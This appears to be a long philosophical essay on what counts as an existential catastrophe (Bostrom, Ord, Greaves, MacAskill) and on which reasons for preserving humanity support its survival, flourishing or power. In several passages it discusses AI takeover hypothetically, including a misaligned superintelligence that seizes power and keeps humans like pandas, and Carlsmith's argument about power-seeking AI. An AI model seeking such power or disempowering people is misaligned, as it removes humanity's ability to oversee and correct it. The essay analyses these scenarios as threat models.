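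When many people make decisions separately, their mistakes tend to differ. If one bank wrongly refuses a loan to a sound business, another may grant it. Chin and colleagues worry that similar AI models, trained on overlapping data, will all make the same mistake at once. They cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses access through software. This is a reason to keep decisions spread among many decision-makers, but they need not be human, since a variety of machines might do better than a population of people who all believed the same thing.

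The objection is harder to answer if a few people already hold all the influence. A dictator might control the whole world through obedient machines until one day they stop obeying him and rule in his place. By Bales's definition, humanity becomes disenfranchised that day, but everyone except the dictator has as little say as before. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. He also points out that disenfranchisement removes a safeguard against extinction, since many decisions are currently made by people who care whether humanity continues. The dictator's subjects may therefore be less safe without him, even though they had no influence while he ruled.

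They may also have lost the prospect of gaining influence later. In 1900 almost no country let women vote in national elections, and today nearly all countries that hold elections do. If someone had made the exclusion permanent in 1900, a woman without the vote would have lost a great deal, and so would her granddaughters. The dictator's subjects can hope to outlive him, persuade his heirs or win control of the machines. Rulers that never died and never changed their minds would end that hope, and so would a human dictator who made his orders last forever.

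## Existential catastrophes that people survive

If a dictator found a way to make his orders last forever, billions of people might live on under them, but most writers on existential risk would still call his rise to power an existential catastrophe. From early on, the term has covered worlds with survivors. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and the second part of this definition can apply even if nobody dies.

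Bostrom reaches this definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He calls a risk terminal if it would kill its victims or permanently prevent them from living as they had hoped to. Examples are a life sentence for one person and permanent enslavement for a people. An existential risk is a terminal risk for all of humankind. A ten-year Nazi-style empire would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could recover from it.

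He then describes four kinds of existential disaster. In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly. In a *crunch*, humans survive but never develop into posthumans, beings with abilities far beyond ours. In a *shriek*, posthumans appear, but their world contains only a tiny part of the good it could have, perhaps because one copied mind has forced its preferences on everyone. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything of value. One of his examples of a crunch is a religious or ecological movement that conquers the world, prevents revolt through surveillance or mind control, and stops technological progress. He compares it to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel in which nearly everyone is content.

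Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. That figure includes both futures in which everyone dies and futures in which people survive, as do the answers to the AI Impacts survey question.

### Bostrom's four classes

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced these categories with four classes based on *technological maturity*. Humanity reaches technological maturity when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. Each class can include outcomes in which people are still alive.

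| Class | What happens | A world with survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Intelligent life from Earth ends before it reaches technological maturity. | A virus leaves everyone alive but unable to reason. |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. | A stable world government blocks new technology forever. |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have, and cannot put this right. | A small population lives in misery in a wrecked ecosystem and leaves its powerful technology unused. |
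| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good. | Hostile aliens seize every settled planet except one barren world, where people scrape by. |

The world government and the miserable population are Bostrom's examples. The virus is Finneron-Burns's Stupid Virus, which belongs under extinction because Bostrom takes "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He thinks an encounter with hostile outsiders, such as aliens, may be the main source of subsequent ruination, though he doesn't describe survivors.

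The names of Bostrom's classes of existential catastrophe are a poor guide to whether people survive. His main example of a "flawed realisation" is a future in which machines without consciousness replace biological minds. Every human could be dead in that world, but it doesn't count as "human extinction" because intelligent life from Earth continues.

Bostrom accepts that an existential catastrophe need not be bad overall, although he expects that most would be. He defines extinction and stagnation in purely descriptive terms, and only his other two classes require a judgement about value. People who lived happily forever at roughly today's level of technology would therefore be in permanent stagnation. He also suggests that permanently ruling out any deep change to human biology might be an existential catastrophe, though someone who wanted *Homo sapiens* to continue just as it is would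 welcome that outcome.

Bostrom's estimates of what the future could hold help explain why a contented world might count as a disaster. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lived for a hundred years, there would be about 10^16 human lives, or 10^18 years of life. But he estimates that the part of the universe we could reach has room for at least 10^34 years of biological human life. People who filled the Earth with good lives until it became uninhabitable would still have achieved only one part in 10^16 of that total.

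This comparison assumes, as Bostrom does for simplicity, that value adds up across lives, so twice as many equally good lives are twice as valuable. Anyone who thinks a vast population is only slightly better than a large one will see a much smaller loss and may not consider it a catastrophe.

### Ord's lasting dystopias

In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the "destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and he includes cases where the destruction is nearly complete. He classifies these catastrophes by the kind of future humanity gets stuck in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation is intact but the future has little or no value.

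He sorts lasting dystopias into three kinds by how many of their inhabitants want them, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Nobody wants an *undesired* dystopia, which might arise if every country had to spend nearly all its income on weapons because its rivals did. Some people want an *enforced* dystopia, such as the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the rulers impose it on everyone else. Most people want a *desired* dystopia.

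Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's examples of desired dystopias. People might commit themselves forever to a single fundamentalist religion, never recognise and end some serious injustice, or replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines feel nothing. Bostrom makes a similar point by imagining a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they could choose a future that looked wonderful but was dismal. Humanity would then have caused an existential catastrophe despite having complete power over its future.

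Ord also argues that if humanity could achieve far more than it has so far, making the present state of the world permanent would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, and might grow up cheerful, but has lost a great deal. The comparison is less straightforward for humanity because the child who misses out on school is the same person who would have benefited, whereas most of the people who would have enjoyed a better future would never exist.

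Ord deliberately doesn't specify how much potential must be lost, except that very little remains. Convergence Analysis would define an existential catastrophe as the loss of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. An event that permanently destroyed 40% of that potential would then not qualify. The group suggests calling such losses "non-existential trajectory changes" and stresses that they can still be important.

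### Lost value, lost expected value and lost potential

"Potential" is a vague word, and Greaves examines what an existential catastrophe destroys. One of her candidate definitions is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value against a baseline in which humanity dies out immediately and painlessly, so it excludes the happiness of distant aliens who never meet us, which would exist either way.

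By this definition, whether a dictator's takeover was an existential catastrophe depends on how long his regime lasts, which nobody can know at the time. The definition may also include too much. Suppose you help a stranger across the road, and the delay changes who meets whom and which children are born. A century later, one of those children becomes a permanent world dictator. Your help has then caused the loss of most of the future's value, but calling it a catastrophe seems odd.

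Greaves prefers to use *expected* value, the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is. An event E is then an existential catastrophe if

EV(now) − EV(if E happens) > α × [EV(now) − EV(if humanity dies out painlessly now)]

EV is the expected value of the future, and α is whatever fraction counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Helping someone across the road no longer qualifies as an existential catastrophe, because it is no more likely than walking past to lead to a dictatorship.

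Bostrom's and Ord's definitions refer to lost potential, which could mean the value of the best future still possible. Greaves tests this reading with a case she calls *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it.

Suppose immediate extinction has a value of 0, and humanity starts with an equal chance of a future worth 100 and one worth 20. The expected value is 60. After the takeover, there is a 99% chance that the regime lasts, which makes the future worth 1, and a 1% chance that it falls, which returns the expected value to 60. The overall expected value is now 99% × 1 + 1% × 60, or 1.59, a loss of about 97%. But the best possible future is still worth 100. If humanity's potential means the value of the best future still possible, humanity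 has lost none of it, even though it will almost certainly live under tyranny until the end.

The escape hatch shows that the best possible future is the wrong measure, because an event can make good futures extremely unlikely without making them impossible. Greaves adds that perhaps no event makes a good future strictly impossible, because even after extinction, random quantum fluctuations could in principle reassemble every human being.

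Greaves also rejects defining "potential" as how well we would expect things to go if humanity followed the best available policy. People worry about permanent dictatorships precisely because they don't expect humanity to act as well as it could, and this measure doesn't account for that worry. She concludes that the most sensible meaning of "potential" is expected value.

Expected value depends on whose probabilities we use and on what it means for an event to bring about a loss. Greaves illustrates the difficulty with an example called *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world, and most people hope to overthrow it. Only the inner circle knows that the regime's AI technology has made it permanent. Suppose everyone else thinks there is a 10% chance that it is permanent, and the future is worth 60 if the regime falls and 1 if it doesn't. Using their probabilities, the expected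 value is 90% × 60 + 10% × 1, or 54.1. If they learned the truth, it would drop to 1.

It would be strange to call the discovery the catastrophe, since the harm occurred when the regime became permanent. Greaves therefore recommends *counterfactual imaging*, which considers only what an event would cause. Learning about the lock-in doesn't cause it, so the 10% stays the same and the discovery causes no loss. She also considers using objective chances, like the one President Kennedy had in mind when he put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". These would also give the right answer here, but it is hard to say which science they should come from.

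She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as the "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", judged by the available evidence. The word "permanent" excludes a case in which a sadist creates and tortures more people this century than are expected to live after 2200, then dies, and the world returns to normal.

Greaves's definition uses extinction as the benchmark for how bad an existential catastrophe must be, which is a problem for people who don't think extinction would be very bad. Some philosophers hold that early extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals. They could still regard a permanent tyranny as a disaster, but they would need a different benchmark to classify it as an existential catastrophe.

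### Why extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi write that human extinction is "neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe". To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a misaligned superintelligent AI that takes power from humanity and creates a future with almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as we have conserved giant pandas. They also mention a permanent totalitarian world regime, and evolutionary processes that wear away everything of value.

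Whether human extinction is sufficient for an existential catastrophe depends on what "human" means. If it means *Homo sapiens*, the species could end without a catastrophe, for example by evolving into something better. Convergence Analysis adds that humanity might die out after fulfilling its potential. But if "human extinction" means the premature end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, it is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, which MacAskill and Assadi quote. Their claim that extinction isn't sufficient is therefore plausible only if "human" is read more narrowly or the extinction comes late enough.

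In the panda case, the AI takes power from people and creates a future of almost no value. Suppose another AI treats people the same way but fills the rest of the galaxy with minds that live wonderful lives. People on Earth have the same food, homes and lack of influence as in the panda case, and they might not know which AI was in charge. Yet on a definition based on impartial value, they have lived through an existential catastrophe only in the first case. A single planet contributes so little to the total that whether the outcome counts as a catastrophe depends almost entirely on what happens elsewhere.

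### Whether disempowerment counts by definition

MacAskill groups permanent disempowerment with extinction, which can hide a disagreement. Two people might agree that AI systems will probably take permanent control but disagree about whether the result will be bleak or splendid. If disempowerment is a catastrophe by definition, both must say that catastrophe is probable, and the optimist can't easily explain that she isn't worried.

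On Greaves's definition, permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe only if it greatly reduces the expected value of the future, which it may often do. Bostrom argues that because we don't yet know what is most valuable, we should preserve our ability to find out and to steer the future accordingly. A humanity without power couldn't correct its own mistakes or those of the machines. This is a reason to expect disempowerment to be bad, but its strength depends on who takes over. If the new rulers were very likely to be wiser and kinder than we are, the expected value of the future could go up.

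Because her definition uses probabilities, it can also classify a takeover as a catastrophe when things go well afterwards. Suppose an AI seizes power when the evidence suggests a 5% chance that it is benevolent, and it turns out to be benevolent. The takeover was an existential catastrophe judged by the evidence at the time, but not judged by the value of the future that follows.

Value-based definitions can leave out a loss of power altogether. If machines permanently took every large decision away from people and the future was excellent, no existential catastrophe would have occurred by these definitions, and a forecast of existential risk would not include that outcome. Counting self-government as part of a future's value would lower the value of the machine-run future, though perhaps not by enough to make it a catastrophe. The final figure still wouldn't show how much of the loss was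 a loss of power.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates disempowerment from catastrophe in his argument about power-seeking AI, which concerns highly capable systems that might pursue control over their surroundings because it would help them achieve other aims. One premise is that such systems will permanently disempower humanity, and another is that this would be an existential catastrophe, so a critic can accept the first and reject the second. Forecasters who report only the final probability hide this distinction. One who sees a 10% chance of disempowerment and an 80% chance that it would be a catastrophe would report 8%, as would one who thinks disempowerment is four times as likely, at 40%, but sees only a 20% chance that it would be a catastrophe.

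Sienicki and Sienicki define an existential event as the occurrence of at least one of human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse or permanent disempowerment. By that definition, people who lived in comfort under machines they could never replace would have suffered an existential event, however good the rest of the future was. But elsewhere they write that a loss of agency is existential only if it is extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's future potential, and that this depends partly on which forms of influence we think matter.

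The formula and the condition agree only if permanent disempowerment always curtails humanity's potential. Whether it does depends again on what "potential" means. If it means what humanity itself could achieve, people who have lost all influence over civilisation have lost nearly all their potential, whatever the machines accomplish. But they may have lost very little if it means the expected value of the future, as Greaves recommends.

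Listing the endpoints separately lets researchers estimate the chance of each, but the estimates are easy to combine wrongly. If each of three endpoints has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 10% if they always occur together and 30% if they never overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each, because the endpoints may not be independent. They also point out that disempowerment can happen gradually, without any disaster, so an estimate that covers only the aftermath of disasters will miss those cases. Proving that disempowerment is permanent is harder still, because even a century of machine rule would show only that people had not yet regained control.

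The three endpoints concern survival, the capacities of civilisation and human agency, and none of them directly measures flourishing. If human governments spent the world's wealth on endless war, as in the earlier case, humanity would not be extinct, civilisation would not have collapsed, and humans would still be making the decisions. But by Greaves's definition, the start of that war could well have been an existential catastrophe.

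## Which goals the reasons for preserving humanity support

People who lived through that endless war would still be alive and in charge of their world. Whether anyone has a reason to keep such a humanity going depends on why its survival matters. The deaths extinction would involve can't be the whole answer, because, as Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and too early. But if humanity survives, other people will outlive them. Philosophers have given at least six reasons to care about that, and these reasons do not all support the same goals.

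### The welfare of future people

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was greater. According to Schubert's *Psychology of existential risk* (2018), this was because he most valued the future that extinction would take away. That future would still be possible after the first war, though the survivors might need centuries to rebuild.

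The argument depends on three premises: each extra good life makes the world better, a surviving humanity could have an enormous number of future members, and their lives would be good on the whole. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) uses similar premises to compare speed with safety. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) summarizes the result: if we count everyone who might ever live, even very long delays in technological development can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk. Suppose a good future would end a billion years from now, with every year equally valuable. A million-year delay would lose 0.1% of that future's value, while raising the probability that it happens by one percentage point would be worth 1% of its value.

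Many people reject the first premise. They think we should improve people's lives, but that creating an extra happy person improves nothing in itself, because nobody misses out if that person is never created. Philosophers call this the *intuition of neutrality*. If it is correct, the unlived lives are not a loss. But the intuition is hard to reconcile with another common belief, that the prospect of a wretched life is a reason not to create someone. Anyone who holds both has to explain why the prospect of a happy life isn't a reason to create someone.

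Even people who accept all three premises may overestimate what a reduction in risk is worth. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines a simple model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, because humanity probably won't last long. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth almost a thousand. Let *v* be the value of a century like this one, and suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a tenth but leaves later risks unchanged. At 20% risk, the policy raises the chance of surviving the century by two percentage points, and surviving is worth 5*v*, so the policy is worth 0.1*v*. At 0.2% risk, it raises the chance by only 0.02 points, but surviving is worth 500*v*,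 so the policy is again worth 0.1*v*. It is worth far more only if risk is high now and falls sharply later. If the risk were 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after that, the policy would be worth 20*v*. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall is weak.

In the same model, with a constant risk of 20% per century, making every century 10% better would add 0.4*v*, and cutting the risk by a tenth in every century would add about 0.56*v*. So someone who cares about total welfare has strong reason to pursue both flourishing and survival. But if *v* is negative, because future lives would be bad on balance, cutting the risk makes things worse.

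Concern for total welfare is always a reason to promote flourishing, but it is a reason to promote survival only if future lives would be good on balance. It supports human power only as a means to welfare. If machines would give people better lives than people would give themselves, it is a reason to let the machines decide. On this view, the welfare of any successors to humanity also matters as much as human welfare.

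### Unfinished projects and unrealised potential

People also work on projects that began before they were born and won't be finished in their lifetimes, such as working out the laws of physics. Extinction would leave these incomplete forever, and Thorstad cites Knutzen among the philosophers who count this as part of the loss. Ord's concern with humanity's potential is broader, since it covers things nobody has started. The argument from unfinished projects assumes that the value of earlier work depends partly on what later people do with it, while the argument from potential assumes only that falling far short of what humanity could become is a loss.

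Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard base a related argument on obligations to the dead. Fanciullo (2024) reports in *Why prevent human extinction?* that they think letting humanity end would wrong past people who made grave sacrifices for later generations. In their view, those sacrifices are worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living.

The main difficulty is that earlier generations' plans don't automatically bind later ones. Two families that have feuded for two centuries also have unfinished business, but no reason to finish it. A project seems to give us a reason to continue it only if it is worth completing, and then we could appeal directly to the good that completing it would do instead. A defender can answer that some of this good depends on the project's history, just as the last chapter of a novel is worth more as the end of that novel than it would be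 on its own.

This reason supports survival for as long as worthwhile projects remain. It supports flourishing where good lives are part of the project, as they are for Kaczmarek and Beard. Whether it supports power depends on what counts as finishing a project. Suppose a town has spent two hundred years building a cathedral, and machines complete it in an afternoon from the original drawings. This satisfies people who wanted the building, but not people who wanted the town to build it. Many of humanity's projects, such as learning to govern ourselves justly, require people to do the work themselves.

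### The final value of humanity

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two answers to why we should ensure humanity's survival. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity is valuable for its own sake (has *final value*), and that the appropriate response to this value is to sustain humanity. Frick likens humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Someone who loves a great painting wants it to last but needn't want as many paintings as possible. Similarly, someone can want humanity to last without believing that every extra happy person improves the world.

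Frick wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state" rather than merely to struggle on. Samuel Scheffler, who defends a similar view, thinks we have reason to extend the chain of human generations under conditions conducive to flourishing.

Fanciullo doubts that anyone can say how much this extra value counts for. Imagine a future with a thousand lives, each either just worth living (+1) or just not worth living (−1). If there are 500 of each, the welfare adds up to zero, and humanity's final value should make this future better than extinction. Now change one life from +1 to −1, bringing the total to −2. If survival is no longer better than extinction, humanity's final value seems to count for less than the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one. If survival is still better, it must stop being better after some larger number of changes, because a thousand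 lives not worth living would presumably be worse than extinction. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose that number.

He also considers the reply that survival and extinction might be *imprecisely equal*, as Bach and Einstein may be in genius. Neither seems the greater genius, yet one more good paper by Einstein wouldn't have put him ahead. But the difficulty returns, because at some point on the way to a thousand bad lives "neither better nor worse" has to become "worse", and any particular point looks arbitrary.

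Fanciullo concedes that he has not shown the view to be false. His objection seems to apply to anyone who values two different things. A judge who cares about both justice and mercy can't state an exact exchange rate between them, and we don't usually conclude that one of them has no value. Frick could also say that humanity's value is large but conditional. A passport is useless the day after it expires, but that doesn't show it was only slightly useful before. Fanciullo compares each future only with extinction, so he measures where the value stops, not how large it was before that.

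Final value supports survival directly, except where lives would be very bad, and on Frick's and Scheffler's versions it supports flourishing too. Whether it also supports human power depends on what makes humanity valuable. A species can survive in a zoo, but many conservationists would feel that something important had been lost. If humanity is valuable partly because people reason about how to live and act on their conclusions, a humanity that machines keep like zoo animals has lost much of what Frick wants to preserve. But such a humanity may keep its value if it is valuable simply as a remarkable kind of creature.

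### The dependence of present lives on later generations

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own death. His *afterlife conjecture* is that many people would then lose interest in much of what they now do. A scientist looking for a cure that may take fifty years would have little reason to continue the work, and even activities with no distant goal might seem pointless. If he is right, we depend on people who don't exist yet for much of what makes our lives worth living.

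One objection is that people still do research and write novels even though nearly everyone knows humanity will end eventually. Perhaps we need humanity to last only a few more generations, rather than thousands. A more damaging objection is that the conjecture concerns what people *expect*. If astronomers kept the asteroid secret, the scientist would work as happily as before. So if our morale were the only reason to preserve humanity, a comforting lie would serve just as well. Scheffler can answer that the scientist wants her work to help someone, not merely to feel that it will, and under the lie she would lose that without knowing it.

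The philosopher Toby Handfield likewise holds that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial, meaning that they come from the attachments and projects of particular people. He attributes these reasons to the final few generations. On his account, it always matters that humanity survives a while longer, because the people alive at the time will want successors, but nobody has the same stake in what happens a million years later.

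The afterlife conjecture supports survival over at least that shorter period, and it supports flourishing for people now alive. It supports flourishing and power for later people only where our own activities depend on later people having them. For example, a poet who writes in Welsh needs later people who can read Welsh and want to. If machines raised her great-grandchildren in comfort but taught them nothing she would recognise, humanity would have survived, but she would have little more reason to write than if the asteroid were coming.

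### The interests of people now alive

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns lists four things that might be wrong with extinction. It would stop millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. On a *contractualist* view, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She concludes that only the pain or death and the trauma count on this view, because they happen to someone. People who are never born can't object to anything. It seems to follow that if everyone alive freely decided to have no children, and nobody suffered as a result, they would do nothing wrong.

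Bostrom's 2026 paper shows how far a concern for existing people can diverge from a concern for humanity. He asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and looks only at the interests of those now alive. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. If it goes well, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

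(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die soon. If the technology added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

In more detailed versions, Bostrom allows the risk to fall while researchers work on safety. For most settings, the best delay is then at most a few years, though it is longer when the initial risk is very high or when people discount distant years.

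The 97% figure depends on averaging. In this calculation, a 97% chance that everybody dies is equivalent to 97% of people certainly dying while the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the second arrangement, even though it raises the average. The calculation also leaves out what people want besides more years. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* pointed out that ordinary people also want the world not to end. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom warns in the posted version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set aside the impersonal perspective and that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors.

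A deeper objection to the approach is that it gives future people no weight. If a factory could make everyone now alive slightly richer by burying a poison that will leak in three hundred years, nobody now alive would have a complaint, but most of us think burying it would still be wrong.

The interests of living people support their own survival and flourishing, but they support humanity's survival only as far as those people care about it or would suffer from its end. They support power to the extent that people want it or need it for protection, though in Bostrom's model losing it may matter little. If life under superintelligence were half as good as life now because people had lost control, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 94%, because 1,400 mediocre years still far outweigh 40 good ones. But if the technology added just 20 years to life, no risk would be acceptable.

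### Option value

Someone who is unsure about all these reasons can still argue for survival from *option value*, the extra value of being able to decide later whether humanity should continue. We may be wrong about what is valuable and about whether humanity's future would be good, and later generations will probably know more than we do. If humanity survives, they can correct our mistakes, or stop having children if they decide that humanity ought to end. Extinction can't be undone, so we should keep humanity going for now and leave the decision to them.

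Suppose extinction is worth 0, and humanity's future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100. If survivors can't influence which it is, the expected value of survival is 0, the same as extinction. Now suppose that when the future is going badly, there is a probability *p* that people change course in time to bring its value up to 0. The expected value of survival is then

½ × 100 + ½ × (1 − p) × (−100) = 50p

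If *p* is 80%, surviving is worth 40 more than extinction. If *p* is zero, it is worth nothing more.

*p* is above zero only if people can notice that things are going badly, want to change them, and have the power to do so. Under a permanent world dictatorship of the kind Greaves describes, billions of people survive and nearly all of them may see what has gone wrong, but they can't overthrow the regime and may not even be able to refuse to have children. Their survival therefore has no option value, though other reasons might still favour it.

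The power in question is influence over the direction of civilisation, not control over one's own daily life. The contented people of the opening case, who choose their meals and hobbies while machines settle everything else, could not correct a mistake in how the machines treat animals or distant planets. Wise and well-meaning machines might correct it, but then the option to correct mistakes would belong to the machines and would be just as valuable if the people were gone. Option value therefore supports either both human survival and human power or neither.

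People with power can also ruin a good future. If they would do so with probability *s*, reducing its value to 0, the expected value of survival becomes 50 × (*p* − *s*). Option value is then positive only if people are more likely to repair a bad future than to ruin a good one.

The most serious objection is that the people in charge when a correction is needed may not want to make it. Futures often go badly because of the people who run them. A cruel government doesn't want to stop being cruel, and the people who want it to stop lack the power to make it. The argument therefore depends on the chance of correction in bad futures, which may be much lower than the chance in general. This objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, since societies have sometimes ended practices that benefited the powerful, such as slavery. It also gives anyone who relies on option value a reason to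 want power widely shared, so that the people who see a mistake have some means of correcting it.

Option value supports flourishing only indirectly. It is a reason to keep the ability to reach a better future, but a separate reason has to explain why that future would be better.

### People who deny that extinction is bad in itself

Torres divides views on extinction into three kinds. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because of how it comes about, for example if it involves fear, pain and early death. On *further-loss views*, it is also bad because of what is lost, such as future welfare or unfinished projects. *Pro-extinctionists* think that a world without us would be better.

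James Lenman's *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) challenges the further-loss views. Humanity will die out sooner or later, and Lenman finds it hard to say, from a timeless and impersonal standpoint, why later should be better. He thinks it makes more sense to care about when humanity ends from the standpoint of one's own generation, which fits the afterlife conjecture. People who accept the first premise of the welfare argument can answer that a later end allows more good lives, but those who share the intuition of neutrality have no answer and should take his challenge seriously.

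David Benatar goes further in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), arguing that coming into existence is always a harm. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. Never existing therefore spares people all the pains of life and deprives them of nothing. Critics object that by this reasoning a life that was joyful except for one pinprick would harm the person who lived it. Greaves notes that Benatar and Todd May also argue from the harm that humans do to other animals. That argument depends largely on facts about animals, and it would lose its force if people stopped harming them.

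*Suffering-focused* views give much more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness. In the option-value example, someone with such a view might value the bad future at −1,000 rather than −100. Survival would then be better than extinction only if the chance of correcting a bad future were above 90%. People with these views therefore have more reason than most to care whether survivors could change course. Handfield expects impartial reasons to count against survival eventually, even if they favour it at first. Our descendants might then face a conflict between an impartial duty to end the species and partial duties to carry on.

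These denials remove the presumption that more centuries of humanity are better than fewer, but none of them makes it acceptable to kill people. A pandemic would still be terrible on an equivalence view because of what it does to its victims, and Benatar's argument against starting lives does not support ending them. The case for flourishing also remains mostly intact, since even someone who hopes that humanity will die out by not having children can want its last members to live well.

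### How people judge extinction when the future is good

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed the public for *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that extinction would be bad. The better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was (r = 0.51). When they were asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. That is close to the midpoint, so the public doesn't clearly endorse the main premise of the welfare argument.

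The main experiments adapted Parfit's comparison. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

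Each participant saw one of up to five versions. One was plain, one was about zebras, and in a third the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. A fourth included a reminder to consider long-term consequences. In the fifth, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless everyone died. There were 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Among participants who gave the expected ranking, the figures show the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

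| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

So Parfit was right about most people's first reaction. But merely mentioning the long term roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, and describing a wonderful future raised it again, to a clear majority. The results for zebras and sterility suggest that people otherwise focus on the victims, though the effect of sterility was not statistically significant in the US sample.

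The reminder and the utopia version differ in more than how happy future people are. The reminder says that recovery is possible after 80% of people die, while the utopia version says that humanity does recover and adds that all human knowledge and culture would be lost if everyone died. Some of the increase may come from these differences. The researchers also didn't include a version with a miserable future, so we can't tell from these results how many people would come to prefer extinction in that case. The description of utopia doesn't mention who governs, so the experiments don't show how much people value human power.

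In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample called extinction within about a century bad, while between 21% and 27% called it neither good nor bad. The reasons American participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. On average, participants considered even a painless extinction bad, so equivalence views don't match what most of them think. But when 251 Americans ranked eight issues for society to work on, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, most of which concern how well people live now.

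### The reasons and the goals

| Reason | Survival | Flourishing | Human power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total future welfare | Only if future lives are good on balance | Yes | Only as a means to welfare |
| Unfinished projects and unrealised potential | Yes, while worthwhile projects remain | Only if good lives are part of the project or potential | Only if people have to do the work themselves |
| Final value of humanity | Yes, unless lives would be very bad | Yes, on Frick's and Scheffler's versions | Only if governing ourselves is part of what makes us valuable |
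| Dependence of present lives on later generations | Yes, for at least a few generations | For people now alive; for later people only if our activities need it | Only if later people must be able to carry on what we value |
| Interests of people now alive | Their own survival; humanity's only as far as it matters to them | Yes, for themselves | Only as far as they want it or need it for protection |
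| Option value | Only together with power | Only indirectly, through better decisions | Only together with survival |

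## Whether a surviving humanity would come to flourish

Whether a surviving humanity would flourish depends on what the survivors did with their world and on how good a future must be to count as flourishing. *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the small research organisation Forethought, sets a very high standard. It concludes that a humanity that avoided catastrophe would probably still achieve only a small part of what it could.

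### MacAskill's two-factor model

MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers:

expected value ≈ S × F

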